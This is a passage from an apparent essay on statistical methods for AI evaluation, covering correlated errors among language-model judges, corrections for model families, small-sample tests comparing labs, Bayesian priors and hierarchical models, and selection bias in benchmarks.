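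Other tasks give similar results. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing companies, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

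### Nine judges worth two

Evaluators often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use several graders to make the grades more reliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

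Kohli recorded for each model which questions it got wrong and correlated these records for all 36 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.391. The design effect then gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time.

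Some of the correlation could come from hard questions that anyone would miss. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among questions on which the human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so human disagreement accounts for little of the dependence. Questions that are easy for people may still be hard for language models in general.

The 95% interval for the effective number is 2.07 to 2.31. Kohli notes that it applies to other questions of this kind but not to other panels of judges. Under the formula, the effective number approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, as the panel grows. Kohli's conclusion that no panel of current models can exceed this limit goes beyond the data, because the pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If every pair in a panel correlated at 0.16, the limit would be about 6.

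*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found even stronger dependence among 15 open models given 529 questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated. It measured each error in powers of ten. Across questions, errors from two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For attempts by different models the correlation was 0.591, and 30 answers with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

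In this study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. With 15 models, most of the 105 pairs are from different families, so the study could easily have missed a moderate family effect. The result still counts against the idea that shared lineage explains all the dependence between models. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations do not identify the cause. Similar training text could produce them, as could features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key, although a check of the key suggested that mistakes were not the main source.

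### An effective number depends on the question

It would be wrong to use Kohli's 2.18 or the 1.65 from the estimation study as M in the formula for a claim about language models, because both are answers to a different question.

Split the error of each model into a part c that all current models share, a part f that its family shares and a part u of its own. If an evaluator averages the answers of M models from F equally represented families, the variance of the average around the truth is

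σ²(c) + σ²(f)/F + σ²(u)/M

The shared part never averages out, so a tenth judge adds almost no information. But an evaluator who wants to know how current models behave is trying to measure the shared part. In the estimation study, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This shared error makes a majority of models a poor guide to the true quantities, but the models' agreement is evidence that current models have this bias. The uncertainty in that claim comes from σ²(f)/F and σ²(u)/M. If the claim extends to future models trained on different data, the uncertainty also includes σ²(c), which testing more of today's models would not reduce.

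An effective number of models also has to be based on their errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models gave the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation compares how much the number of "relevant" votes varied between packages with how much it would vary if every vote had the same 8% chance of being "relevant", whatever the package. It therefore counts real differences between packages as dependence between models. Five perfect models would get an effective number of 1 because they would agree on every package.

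In a regression across models, the effective number of independent observations can differ between predictors. For example, 12 models might form six pairs of siblings, with a standard deviation of 10 points between models and a correlation of 0.6 between siblings.

| Comparison of six models with six others | Standard error | Number of unrelated models with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings on the same side, for example open against closed | 7.3 points | 7.5 |
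| No siblings | 5.8 | 12 |
| Siblings on opposite sides, for example before and after safety training | 3.7 | 30 |

When a comparison puts models from the same family in the same group, their results are partly redundant, and the design effect of 1.6 applies. When it splits them between the two groups, whatever they have in common cancels out of the difference, as task difficulty does in the paired comparison of A and B. An evaluator studying a feature that varies within families can therefore learn more from 12 related models than from 12 unrelated ones, but the unrelated models are more informative if the feature is the same throughout each family.

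### The correction from evolutionary biology

Biologists have faced the same problem with species. Joseph Felsenstein described it in 1985, and Arcadia Science (2025) illustrates his argument with 200 species. If 100 of them descend unchanged from one ancestor and the other 100 from a second, the dataset has an effective sample size of two.

Suppose 100 language models are fine-tuned from a base model with a large vocabulary and 100 from a base model with a small one, and the first base happens to refuse more requests. Across the 200 fine-tunes, vocabulary size and refusals will correlate strongly, with a tiny p-value. Any two bases that differ in both features would produce such a correlation. Felsenstein's solution, *independent contrasts*, replaces the raw values with the differences across each branching point of the family tree. Vocabulary size never changes within either family, so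 only the contrast between the two bases is informative, and one contrast cannot establish a relationship.

*Generalized least squares* does the same kind of correction inside a regression. Ordinary regression treats all models as independent. The generalized version uses a matrix V, in which each entry is the expected covariance between two models:

β̂ = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀV⁻¹y

Here y contains the models' scores, X their features and β̂ the estimated effects. In the simplest model of evolution, a trait drifts at random along each branch of the tree, so the covariance between two species' trait values is proportional to how long they shared a history before they split.

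For example, models P and Q are fine-tunes of the same base and share 80% of their history, while R is unrelated to both. They score 70, 72 and 50, for a plain average of 64. Because P and Q largely repeat each other, generalized least squares gives them a weight of 0.26 each and R a weight of 0.47, which lowers the average to 61. The three models count as about 2.1 independent observations. If no two models shared any history, the tree would be a star, with all branches meeting at one point, and the correction would change nothing. Blomberg and colleagues make this point in a passage quoted at carlboettiger.info (2010).

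A simpler remedy is a random effect for each family. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, a textbook chapter, shows that this is closely related to a phylogenetic model. *Computational Typology* (2025), which deals with human languages, criticizes family effects for ignoring the structure inside a family. For language models, a family effect would treat two fine-tunes of the same checkpoint as no more closely related than two separately trained models that share a brand name.

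Regressions across language models do not yet seem to use a correction based on a family tree. PhyloLM comes closest. Yax and colleagues used its distances between models to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they tested each prediction on a family left out of the fitting. This tests the predictions fairly, but it does not correct the standard error of a regression coefficient. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reduced 148 models to the best-scoring one from each of 96 families. Its main estimate, the number of separate dimensions in the benchmark scores, fell from 4.80 to 4.33. This check is easy to run, but it discards a third of the models and keeps only the strongest of each family. It also identifies families by the first part of a model's name, which would not have connected text-unicorn with Writer's model.

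An evaluator who wanted to build V for language models would have to work with an uncertain tree, because developers of closed models seldom publish their models' ancestry. Linguists handle this kind of uncertainty by repeating the analysis over many possible trees, as *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) did with 1,000 likely trees for a group of languages. The history may also not be a tree, because developers can merge two models into one that has two parents. The Hugging Face records used in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) include merges as a relation type and list 3.02 million parent-child links for 1.86 million models. A tree always has fewer links than members, though some of the extra links could be duplicate records.

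Branch lengths are even harder to determine. Measured by training tokens, Llemma shares about 73% of its history with Llama 2. That figure may be reasonable for general knowledge, but it would be a poor guide to refusals, which a short round of safety training can change almost completely. Each outcome may therefore need its own V. For this reason, biologists estimate how strongly a trait follows the tree, known as its *phylogenetic signal*, before relying on the tree. With 10 or 20 models, that estimate would be very uncertain.

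A tree also omits similarities that models acquire in other ways, such as by training on the same web text or on the same older model's output. An evaluator could include these by filling V with PhyloLM's similarities instead. But those are calculated from the models' outputs, and if the outcome is also a feature of the outputs, the correction might absorb part of the effect being estimated. Until somebody has tested these choices, it would be sensible to report the result with all models, with a family effect and with one model per family, and to treat a finding that appears in only one of these analyses as unsettled.

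### Three open labs and three closed labs

Comparisons between kinds of labs have even fewer independent units. In another invented example, three closed labs' models refuse 94%, 91% and 88% of a set of harmful requests, and three open labs' models refuse 79%, 74% and 66%. The group averages differ by 18 points, and the groups do not overlap.

A permutation test calculates how often the gap would be this large if the labels "open" and "closed" had nothing to do with refusals. Six labs can be split into three "open" and three "closed" in only 20 ways. The actual split gives the largest possible gap, and swapping the labels gives an equally large gap in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the smallest this test can give with three labs in each group.

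| Labs | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 open, 3 closed | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 open, 4 closed | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 open, 5 closed | 252 | 0.008 |

With four labs on each side, only complete separation can be significant, because the next most extreme division already has a p-value of 0.057. If the evaluator tests two outcomes and applies the Bonferroni correction, even complete separation is not significant, because its p-value of 0.029 is above the corrected threshold of 0.025.

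Testing ten models from each of the six labs does not lower the smallest p-value a permutation test can produce. All ten models from a lab carry the same label, so the labels have to be shuffled among whole labs. Shuffling the 60 models separately would allow far more arrangements and could give a tiny p-value, but it would treat each lab's habits as ten independent observations.

An ordinary t-test on the six refusal rates gives p = 0.012. The added confidence comes from assuming that refusal rates follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Three labs per group are too few to confirm this, and in the example the open labs' rates are twice as spread out as the closed labs' rates. An analyst could also use outside evidence on how much labs usually differ as a Bayesian prior, but the answer would then depend partly on that prior.

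Even a small p-value would not show that openness caused the difference, because labs are not randomly assigned to release their weights. Closed labs may have larger models, newer models or bigger safety teams. They may also run filters that block a request before it reaches the model, so the evaluator would be comparing a whole service with a bare model. Testing conditions can also line up with openness. In the persuasion study, researchers ran ten open models locally and reached five models, including both closed ones, through their providers' interfaces.

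Regression can adjust for such differences only if the labs vary enough. With six labs, a regression with an intercept and terms for openness, model size and release date uses four of the six degrees of freedom. With only two left, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30. Two more adjustments would fit the six rates perfectly, making it impossible to estimate the error. If all three closed labs have larger models than all three open ones, adjusting for size also requires extrapolating the relationship between size and refusals beyond the sizes observed in each group.

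Open and closed models from the same lab make a better comparison, because the lab's staff and much of its training data stay the same. Didenko and colleagues' panel includes such a pair from OpenAI, the closed GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss-120b. But these two models differ in more than openness. They are also only one pair from one lab, so a general claim about openness would need similar pairs from other labs.

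Some evaluators would deny that the labs are a sample. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a study may include all of them. The labs are then an apparent population, as Berk, Western and Weiss described, because there are no others to sample. On this view, the 18-point gap is a fact about these six labs' models, and its only uncertainty comes from the choice of requests and run-to-run noise. A regulator deciding which of the six needs closer inspection can use the gap without any test across labs.

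The argument does not extend to the claim that releasing weights makes models less safe, because that claim is about what the same labs would do under a different policy and about labs that do not exist yet. A complete list of labs is also not a complete list of their models. A lab's next model may refuse far more or far fewer requests than its current one, and the six rates do not show how much a lab's refusal rate changes between releases.

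## Do Bayesian priors make the inference valid?

Three labs, five models or a dozen repositories are too few for most standard methods. Bayesian statistics can produce an answer from a sample of any size, because the analyst adds a prior, which is an assumption about which answers are plausible. Its supporters in AI evaluation recommend it for small samples and for tasks that share a source. It may also seem to remove the need for random sampling, since a Bayesian probability describes the analyst's uncertainty rather than how often a result would occur if the evaluation were repeated.

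### Prior and posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity θ before the analyst sees the results. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the results:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × probability of the results if θ is the true value

A *95% credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the prior and the rest of the model are right, θ lies inside it with 95% probability. Many people misread an ordinary confidence interval this way.

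Model A solved 400 of 500 tasks. Suppose that, before seeing this result, the analyst considered every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the *Beta-Bernoulli model*, the posterior after s successes and f failures is then a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, so this prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data. A's credible interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as the ordinary confidence interval of 76.5% to 83.5%.

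The prior can matter more in a comparison. Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points, with a standard error of 2. With a flat prior on the gap, the probability that A is better is about 98%. But if earlier comparisons suggest that true gaps between such models are nearly always below 4 points, the analyst might use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The posterior is then centred on 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8, and the probability that A is better falls to 92%.

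### Small samples

If a model solves all 20 tasks in an evaluation, its ordinary standard error is zero, so a confidence interval based on the normal distribution runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 tasks. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They missed it more often with fewer tasks, and bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

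Beta-Bernoulli credible intervals had close to the right coverage at every size, but so did a frequentist method from 1927, the *Wilson interval*. It contains every success rate θ that satisfies

|observed rate − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The ordinary interval uses the observed rate to compute the standard error, while Wilson's uses each candidate value of the true rate. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, Wilson's interval runs from 83.9% to 100% and the Beta-Bernoulli interval from 83.9% to 99.9%. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli methods work similarly, since Wilson's interval is centred on the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the data.

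The Bayesian method had an advantage in this simulation because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same prior that the method uses. Among all simulated evaluations with a given result, the true rates then follow the posterior exactly, so 95% of them must fall inside the 95% credible interval. This guarantees that the credible interval's average coverage is correct, a guarantee that Wilson's interval did not have.

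Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew the true success rates from three other distributions, concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%, and tried fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, while keeping the Bayesian method's uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide in the smallest samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of tasks grew. Their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal method. For a single success rate, then, the Bayesian method's good performance does not depend on the prior matching the true distribution.

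### The frequentist reply

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) agrees that normal and bootstrap intervals are unsafe for small evaluations but mostly recommends frequentist replacements. His software package, evalstats, chooses a method based on the data. He selected its defaults by simulating evaluations with success rates from 2% to 98% and recording both the average and the worst coverage.

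| Interval for one success rate | Average coverage | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.826 | 0.166 |
| Bootstrap | 0.825 | 0.166 |
| Wilson | 0.953 | 0.908 |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian, with a slightly different prior) | 0.956 | 0.890 |

The normal interval does so badly at the extremes because small samples often contain no successes. With a true rate of 2% and ten tasks, this happens 82% of the time, and the interval shrinks to a point at zero. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals perform about equally well, and Arawjo chose Wilson to keep the package consistently frequentist.

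For paired pass-or-fail comparisons, Arawjo prefers a method by Bonett and Price to the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues proposed.

| Interval for a paired difference | Average coverage | Worst coverage | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett and Price | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.012 | 0.204 |
| Bayesian, paired | 0.974 | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.244 |

Bonett and Price's method performs better in the worst case and runs about 80 times faster. Both methods have average false-positive rates well below the nominal 5%, but the Bayesian method detects real differences more often. An evaluator who cares mainly about power could reasonably choose the Bayesian method.

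Bonett and Price also add invented observations, one disagreement in favor of each model, before computing a normal interval. For A and B, the counts become 61 and 41 disagreements in 502 tasks, and the interval is still 0.1 to 7.9 points. Arawjo himself uses a Bayesian interval for paired ratings on a 1-to-5 scale because it was narrower. In small samples, choosing between Bayesian and frequentist methods therefore matters less than avoiding the unadjusted normal interval.

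### Partial pooling

Bayesian models offer more when the data have several groups. Suppose A solves 80% of tasks overall but 5 of 10 in cybersecurity. The 50% could reflect a real weakness or bad luck. *Partial pooling* pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average:

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of A's true success rate between subjects, and σ is the standard error of the average within this subject. If τ is 10 points and σ is about 12.6, then w is 0.38 and the estimate for cybersecurity is 68%. With 50 successes in 100 tasks, σ falls to 4 points and the estimate falls to 54%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends this kind of model as an alternative to the bootstrap when some parts of an evaluation have few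 questions, but warns that prior knowledge can be hard to turn into a distribution.

With many groups, an analyst can estimate the prior from the data. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses this approach to predict a model's reliability over many runs from its results in a few. A model with a 90% chance of solving a task passes five runs in a row 59% of the time. Someone who treats the observed 100% as the true pass rate would predict that it also passes 60 in a row, but the chance of that is 0.2%.

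Tironi and colleagues fitted a distribution of success rates across all the tasks in a benchmark and used it to correct such estimates. They compared predictions from five runs with the full record of 80 runs per task. The average error in two measures of performance over 60 runs fell from 13.7 points to 1.4 on a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions, and from 12.9 to 4.8 on a set of 30 mathematics tasks. Once the number of runs reached the number they wanted to predict, direct estimates without a prior were more accurate.

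### A prior on the strength of clustering

Partial pooling also gives a Bayesian version of the clustered standard error. Bowyer and colleagues let each cluster t have its own success rate θ_t around the overall rate θ:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

A large d means that the clusters are alike. In simulations of small evaluations, neither ordinary nor clustered normal intervals had the right coverage, but credible intervals from this model did at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues did not test the corrections that economists use when there are few clusters.

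They also checked this model with other distributions of the overall rate, and the credible intervals still performed well. But in every check they drew d from the same distribution that the method uses as its prior, so they did not test how the intervals perform when the prior on the strength of clustering is wrong.

That prior is more informative than it looks. In this model the intraclass correlation ρ equals 1/(1 + d), and d has an exponential prior with mean 1. This puts half the probability on ρ above 0.59 and only about one part in 8,000 on ρ below 0.1. The prior would suit GSM-Symbolic, where Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 between variants of the same template, but not SWE-bench Verified, where a typical submission had a ρ of 0.034 between repositories.

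The published code makes the restriction almost absolute, because it draws 10,000 values from the prior and reweights them by how well they fit the data. Only about one of those values would have a ρ below 0.1. If SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks were split equally among its 12 repositories, using a ρ of 0.1 instead of 0.034 would make the standard error nearly 1.5 times as large as it should be. This error is cautious, and an analyst could fix it with a wider prior and a better sampling method. But a prior that does little harm to the estimate of a success rate can still strongly affect the estimate of the spread between groups.

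### HiBayES, level by level

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has extended partial pooling to whole evaluation programs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package for data with five levels.

| Level | Example | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | A second attempt at the same task | Luck in one run |
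| Item | One programming problem | Difficulty of the task |
| Subdomain | All the problems in one coding benchmark | Difficulty of the benchmark |
| Domain | Coding or reasoning | Difficulty of the kind of work |
| Model | A or B | Overall ability |

A simple model with all of these levels would give the probability p of success as

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + model + domain + subdomain + item

Each term after μ is a random effect with its own standard deviation, and each repeat succeeds independently with probability p. A low score on one reasoning benchmark then lowers the estimate for another reasoning benchmark, especially if the second has little data. The formula assumes that the gap between two models, in log-odds, is the same in every domain, so an evaluator who wants to know whether model A is better than model B at coding but worse at reasoning has to add a separate effect for each combination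 of model and domain.

Luettgau and colleagues give safety thresholds as one reason to use such a model. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model answers 25% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. A score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%, so an average alone is a poor basis for the decision. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, the uniform prior gives a probability of about 88% that its true rate is above 25%. The policy can then require the safeguards once that probability reaches a chosen level.

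*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that uses the HiBayES package, compares ordinary intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and a benchmark for AI agents. Ordinary intervals and the single-item bootstrap, which ignore how the data are grouped, gave biased estimates of performance that could make models appear to differ when they do not. The cluster bootstrap's estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

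Some of this stability comes from the pooling formula. With a weight of 0.38, a 10-point change in a group's average moves its estimate by less than 4 points. The estimate would be just as stable if the formula pulled it towards the wrong value, so stability is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known truth, such as Tironi and colleagues' 80 runs.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to bootstrap grouped data, the cluster bootstrap and a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples people and then resamples the texts each person wrote. The hierarchical version gives wider intervals. The paper also proposes adding an invented person to the data before resampling. If an evaluation's tasks all came from one repository, adding an invented repository would give the interval some width, where the plain cluster bootstrap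 gives none. That width would come from the analyst's choice of invented data, as it would come from the choice of prior in a Bayesian analysis.

### Any sample size, and no correction for multiple comparisons?

Luettgau and colleagues write that multilevel models can handle a dataset of any size, whereas a rule of thumb for conventional tests is 20 to 30 observations per group. Arawjo's package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks. A Bayesian model always produces a posterior, and partial pooling prevents extreme estimates for small groups. But with little data the posterior stays close to the prior, so the interval's accuracy depends on whether that prior was reasonable.

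They also claim that a multilevel model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all its parameters at once. That reason is insufficient, because an ordinary regression does the same, and using one to test every pair among six equally good AI models without a correction would still produce false positives.

Partial pooling is a better reason, because it pulls the models' scores together. Let σ be the standard error of each model's score, let τ be the standard deviation of the models' true abilities, and assume independent errors. Pooling multiplies the gap between two models by w and its standard error by √w, so the z-score becomes

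pooled z = √w × ordinary z

If τ equals σ, then w is 0.5, and the credible interval excludes zero only if the gap's ordinary z-score exceeds 2.77. The Bonferroni threshold for six models is 2.94. If τ is three times σ, the Bayesian threshold falls to 2.07, close to the uncorrected 1.96, though false alarms matter less when most models really do differ.

The protection therefore depends on τ. If all six models are equally good and the data show this clearly, the estimate of τ will be close to zero and pooling will remove most false positives. But six models provide little information about τ, so the prior on τ largely determines how strong the correction is. An analyst who gives every model a separate flat prior gets no pooling and so no protection. Arawjo recommends explicit corrections for simultaneous comparisons, which have the advantage that readers can see how strict they are.

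Evaluators can compare two models directly by using the posterior of the difference between their scores. To claim equivalence, they can check whether this posterior lies within a margin fixed in advance, such as 2 points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two models differ if their credible intervals don't overlap, and are equivalent if the intervals overlap fully, but both rules can mislead. A's and B's separate intervals overlap even though the interval for their paired difference excludes zero. Two wide intervals can also overlap fully because the evaluation had too few tasks to tell the models apart.

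### Clusters found from the text

HiBayES needs labels that say which tasks belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the prompts themselves, using an algorithm that clusters prompts with similar embeddings. The number of clusters is unknown, so the method tries many values and gives more weight to those that fit the observed successes. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability.

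Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that looks for security weaknesses in language models. They ran two small models 25 times on each prompt. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method also predicted results on held-out prompts with average errors 4% to 73% smaller than those of the simpler methods.

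Its overall score means something different from the usual one, because every cluster counts equally, whatever its size. Suppose 90 near-identical prompts form one cluster with a 20% success rate, and 10 unrelated prompts, each forming its own cluster, succeed 80% of the time. The ordinary average is 26%, and the average over the 11 clusters is 75%. The cluster average is appropriate if the 90 prompts are redundant copies, but the ordinary average is better if real attackers use that kind of prompt 90% of the time.

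The method's intervals can also be narrower than the ordinary ones, which is odd for a correction that reduces the effective sample size. On one attack set, the ordinary estimate for the model Mamba-2.8B was 31%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. With embeddings, the estimate was 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. With clusters labelled by people, it was 20%, well outside that interval.

This is probably because the model averages over the clusters it found in this set of prompts. With 25 runs per prompt, it estimates the clusters' success rates quite precisely. The interval does not account for the different clusters that another set of prompts would contain, so it is closer to an interval for benchmark accuracy than for generalized accuracy.

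The interval also depends on the choice of embedding. On another attack set, Pythia-2.8B's interval was 64% to 69% with the main embedding and 70% to 76% with a simpler one based on word counts. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one omits a good deal of uncertainty about how to form the clusters. Evaluators using this method should report results from several embeddings and say whether each cluster or each prompt gets equal weight.

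### Three labs and a new one

A prior's influence is easiest to see when there are very few groups. Suppose models from three labs refuse 70%, 80% and 90% of a set of harmful requests, and each rate is based on so many requests that its error is negligible. A regulator wants to predict the refusal rate for a fourth lab.

If labs' rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the analyst has no prior opinion about its centre, the prediction for a new lab is centred on 80% with standard deviation

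τ × √(1 + 1/3)

The 1 accounts for the new lab's deviation from the average, and the 1/3 accounts for the error in estimating that average from three labs. If τ is 5 points, the 95% range is about ±11 points. If τ is 15, the range is about ±34 points, and its upper end is above 100% because a bell curve has no upper limit. Working with log-odds would keep the range between 0 and 100% but would still require a value for τ.

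The three rates are about four times as probable if τ is 15 as if it is 5, which is weak evidence for choosing between these values. A 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 5 to 63 points. Testing more requests would not narrow it, because the labs' own rates are already known. With 30 labs and the same observed spread, the interval would run from 8 to 13 points.

A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on τ instead of fixing its value. One choice is a *half-normal* distribution, the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 10 points, it gives a 95% probability that τ is below about 20.

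| Prior on τ | 95% range for a new lab |
|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 5 points | 80% ± 20 |
| Half-normal, scale 10 points | 80% ± 28 |
| Half-normal, scale 20 points | 80% ± 40 |
| Every value of τ equally likely | 80% ± 207 |

The last row shows that a prior meant to be uninformative can have absurd consequences. This prior treats a spread of 1,000 points between labs as being as plausible as one of 10, and three labs provide too little data to firmly rule out the large values. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Andrew Gelman (2006) demonstrated the same problem with data from three schools. He recommended a prior that gives somewhat less weight to implausibly large values. He also warned against the popular inverse-gamma prior with very small parameters, because results can depend heavily on those parameters when the true spread may be close to zero.

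With few groups, a report should therefore state the prior on τ in the units of the score, explain where it came from, and repeat the analysis with clearly narrower and wider priors. It should also compare the prior with the posterior for τ, because if the two are nearly the same, the data have added little. Most usefully, it can state whether the practical conclusion changes with the prior. In this example, the lower end of the range for a new lab is 60%, 52% or 40% under the three half-normal priors. The claim that a new lab would probably refuse at least half of the requests therefore holds under the first two priors but not under the third.

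*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of check into its method by starting with a set of priors and reporting the range of posteriors they produce. The range depends on which priors are in the set, so leaving out an unwelcome one can still make the result look firmer than it is.

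### Exchangeability and ignorable selection

Even the widest range in the table depends on the assumption that the fourth lab resembles the first three. Bayesians express this assumption as *exchangeability*, the judgment that relabelling the units would not change one's beliefs about them. An analyst may consider the four labs exchangeable if she knows nothing that distinguishes them, but should not if she knows that the first three volunteered for testing and the fourth refused.

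Exchangeability takes the place that random sampling has in frequentist statistics. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an unlimited series of passes and failures as exchangeable must assign probabilities as if each result were an independent draw with the same unknown success rate θ:

P(k passes and n − k failures in a given order) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(θ) dθ

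The function p(θ) is the prior. The theorem lets a Bayesian analyze hand-picked tasks without claiming that anybody drew them at random. But to generalize from A's 500 tasks, the analyst has to judge that unseen tasks are exchangeable with them, and if the builder picked unusually hard tasks, that is a reason to think they aren't.

Donald Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may leave the selection process out of the calculation. Let I record which tasks are in the benchmark, and let x stand for everything else in the model, such as the subject of each task. Selection is *ignorable* if

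P(I | seen scores, unseen scores, x) = P(I | seen scores, x)

and if the unknown quantities that govern selection tell the analyst nothing about those that govern the scores. The full posterior includes a factor for the probability of selecting these tasks, averaged over the unseen scores. Under Rubin's conditions that factor does not depend on the unseen scores or on the model's ability, so it cancels out. Otherwise the usual posterior is wrong, even with a perfect prior on ability.

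Whether the condition holds depends on what the model includes. If a builder chose too many algorithm puzzles but picked tasks fairly within each type, an analyst can ignore the selection only if the model includes task type. Similarly, in private testing on Chatbot Arena, when a lab publishes only the best rating among 27 identical variants, luck makes that rating too high. An analyst who has all 27 ratings can ignore how the lab picked the winner, because the choice depends only on those ratings, and partial pooling will pull the winner's estimate back towards the others. An analyst who has only the published rating needs a model of the unpublished ones to make this correction.

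Suppose, finally, that the builder of the 500 tasks preferred ones that models like A tend to fail, and that the data don't record this preference. Suppose the builder was r times as likely to keep a task that A would fail as one that A would solve. A solved 400 tasks and failed 100, so its observed odds of success are 4 to 1, and its odds in the whole pool of tasks are 4r to 1.

| r | A's success rate in the pool |
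|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 89% |

The 500 results fit all three rows equally well, and so would 50,000 results from the same builder. Leaving r out of the analysis means assuming that it equals 1. An analyst can instead put a prior on r, and the interval will then accurately reflect that prior, but the data will not correct the prior if it is wrong.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly criticize Miller's method and HiBayES for implicitly assuming that the test data represent real use, without specifying how often users bring each kind of task. Their own method adds explicit weights for each kind of task, but within each kind it still treats the tested tasks as independent draws from what users will ask. A benchmark builder who prefers hard Python problems would therefore bias its estimate for Python.

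## Can reweighting or random sampling correct for selection?

An evaluator who suspects selection bias can reweight the existing tasks to resemble the use that the claim is about, or draw new tasks at random from a list of the tasks that make up that use. Both remedies require information from outside the benchmark.

### How large the error can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a formula for the error of an average taken over part of a population:

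sample average − population average = κ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across the population. κ is the correlation across the population between a task's score and whether the task is in the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any method of selection.

Suppose model A would solve 80% of a pool of one million tasks, so that σ is 0.4. A benchmark contains 500 of them, and κ is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 44.7 × 0.4, or about 9 points, and A scores 89% instead of 80%. The ordinary 95% interval runs from about 86% to 92% and misses the true value. Meng also gives the number of random draws that would have the same typical error:

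effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) κ²)

In the example this is 20, so the 500 tasks are worth about 20 random ones.

Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means here that the builder was twice as likely to include a task that A solves as one that A fails. The correlation is small only because the builder left out nearly every task, whether or not A solves it.

If κ stayed at 0.005 as the benchmark grew to 5,000 tasks, the error would fall to 2.8 points. If the builder's twofold preference stayed the same instead, κ would rise to about 0.016 and the error would remain at 9 points. The second assumption seems more natural for a builder with fixed habits.

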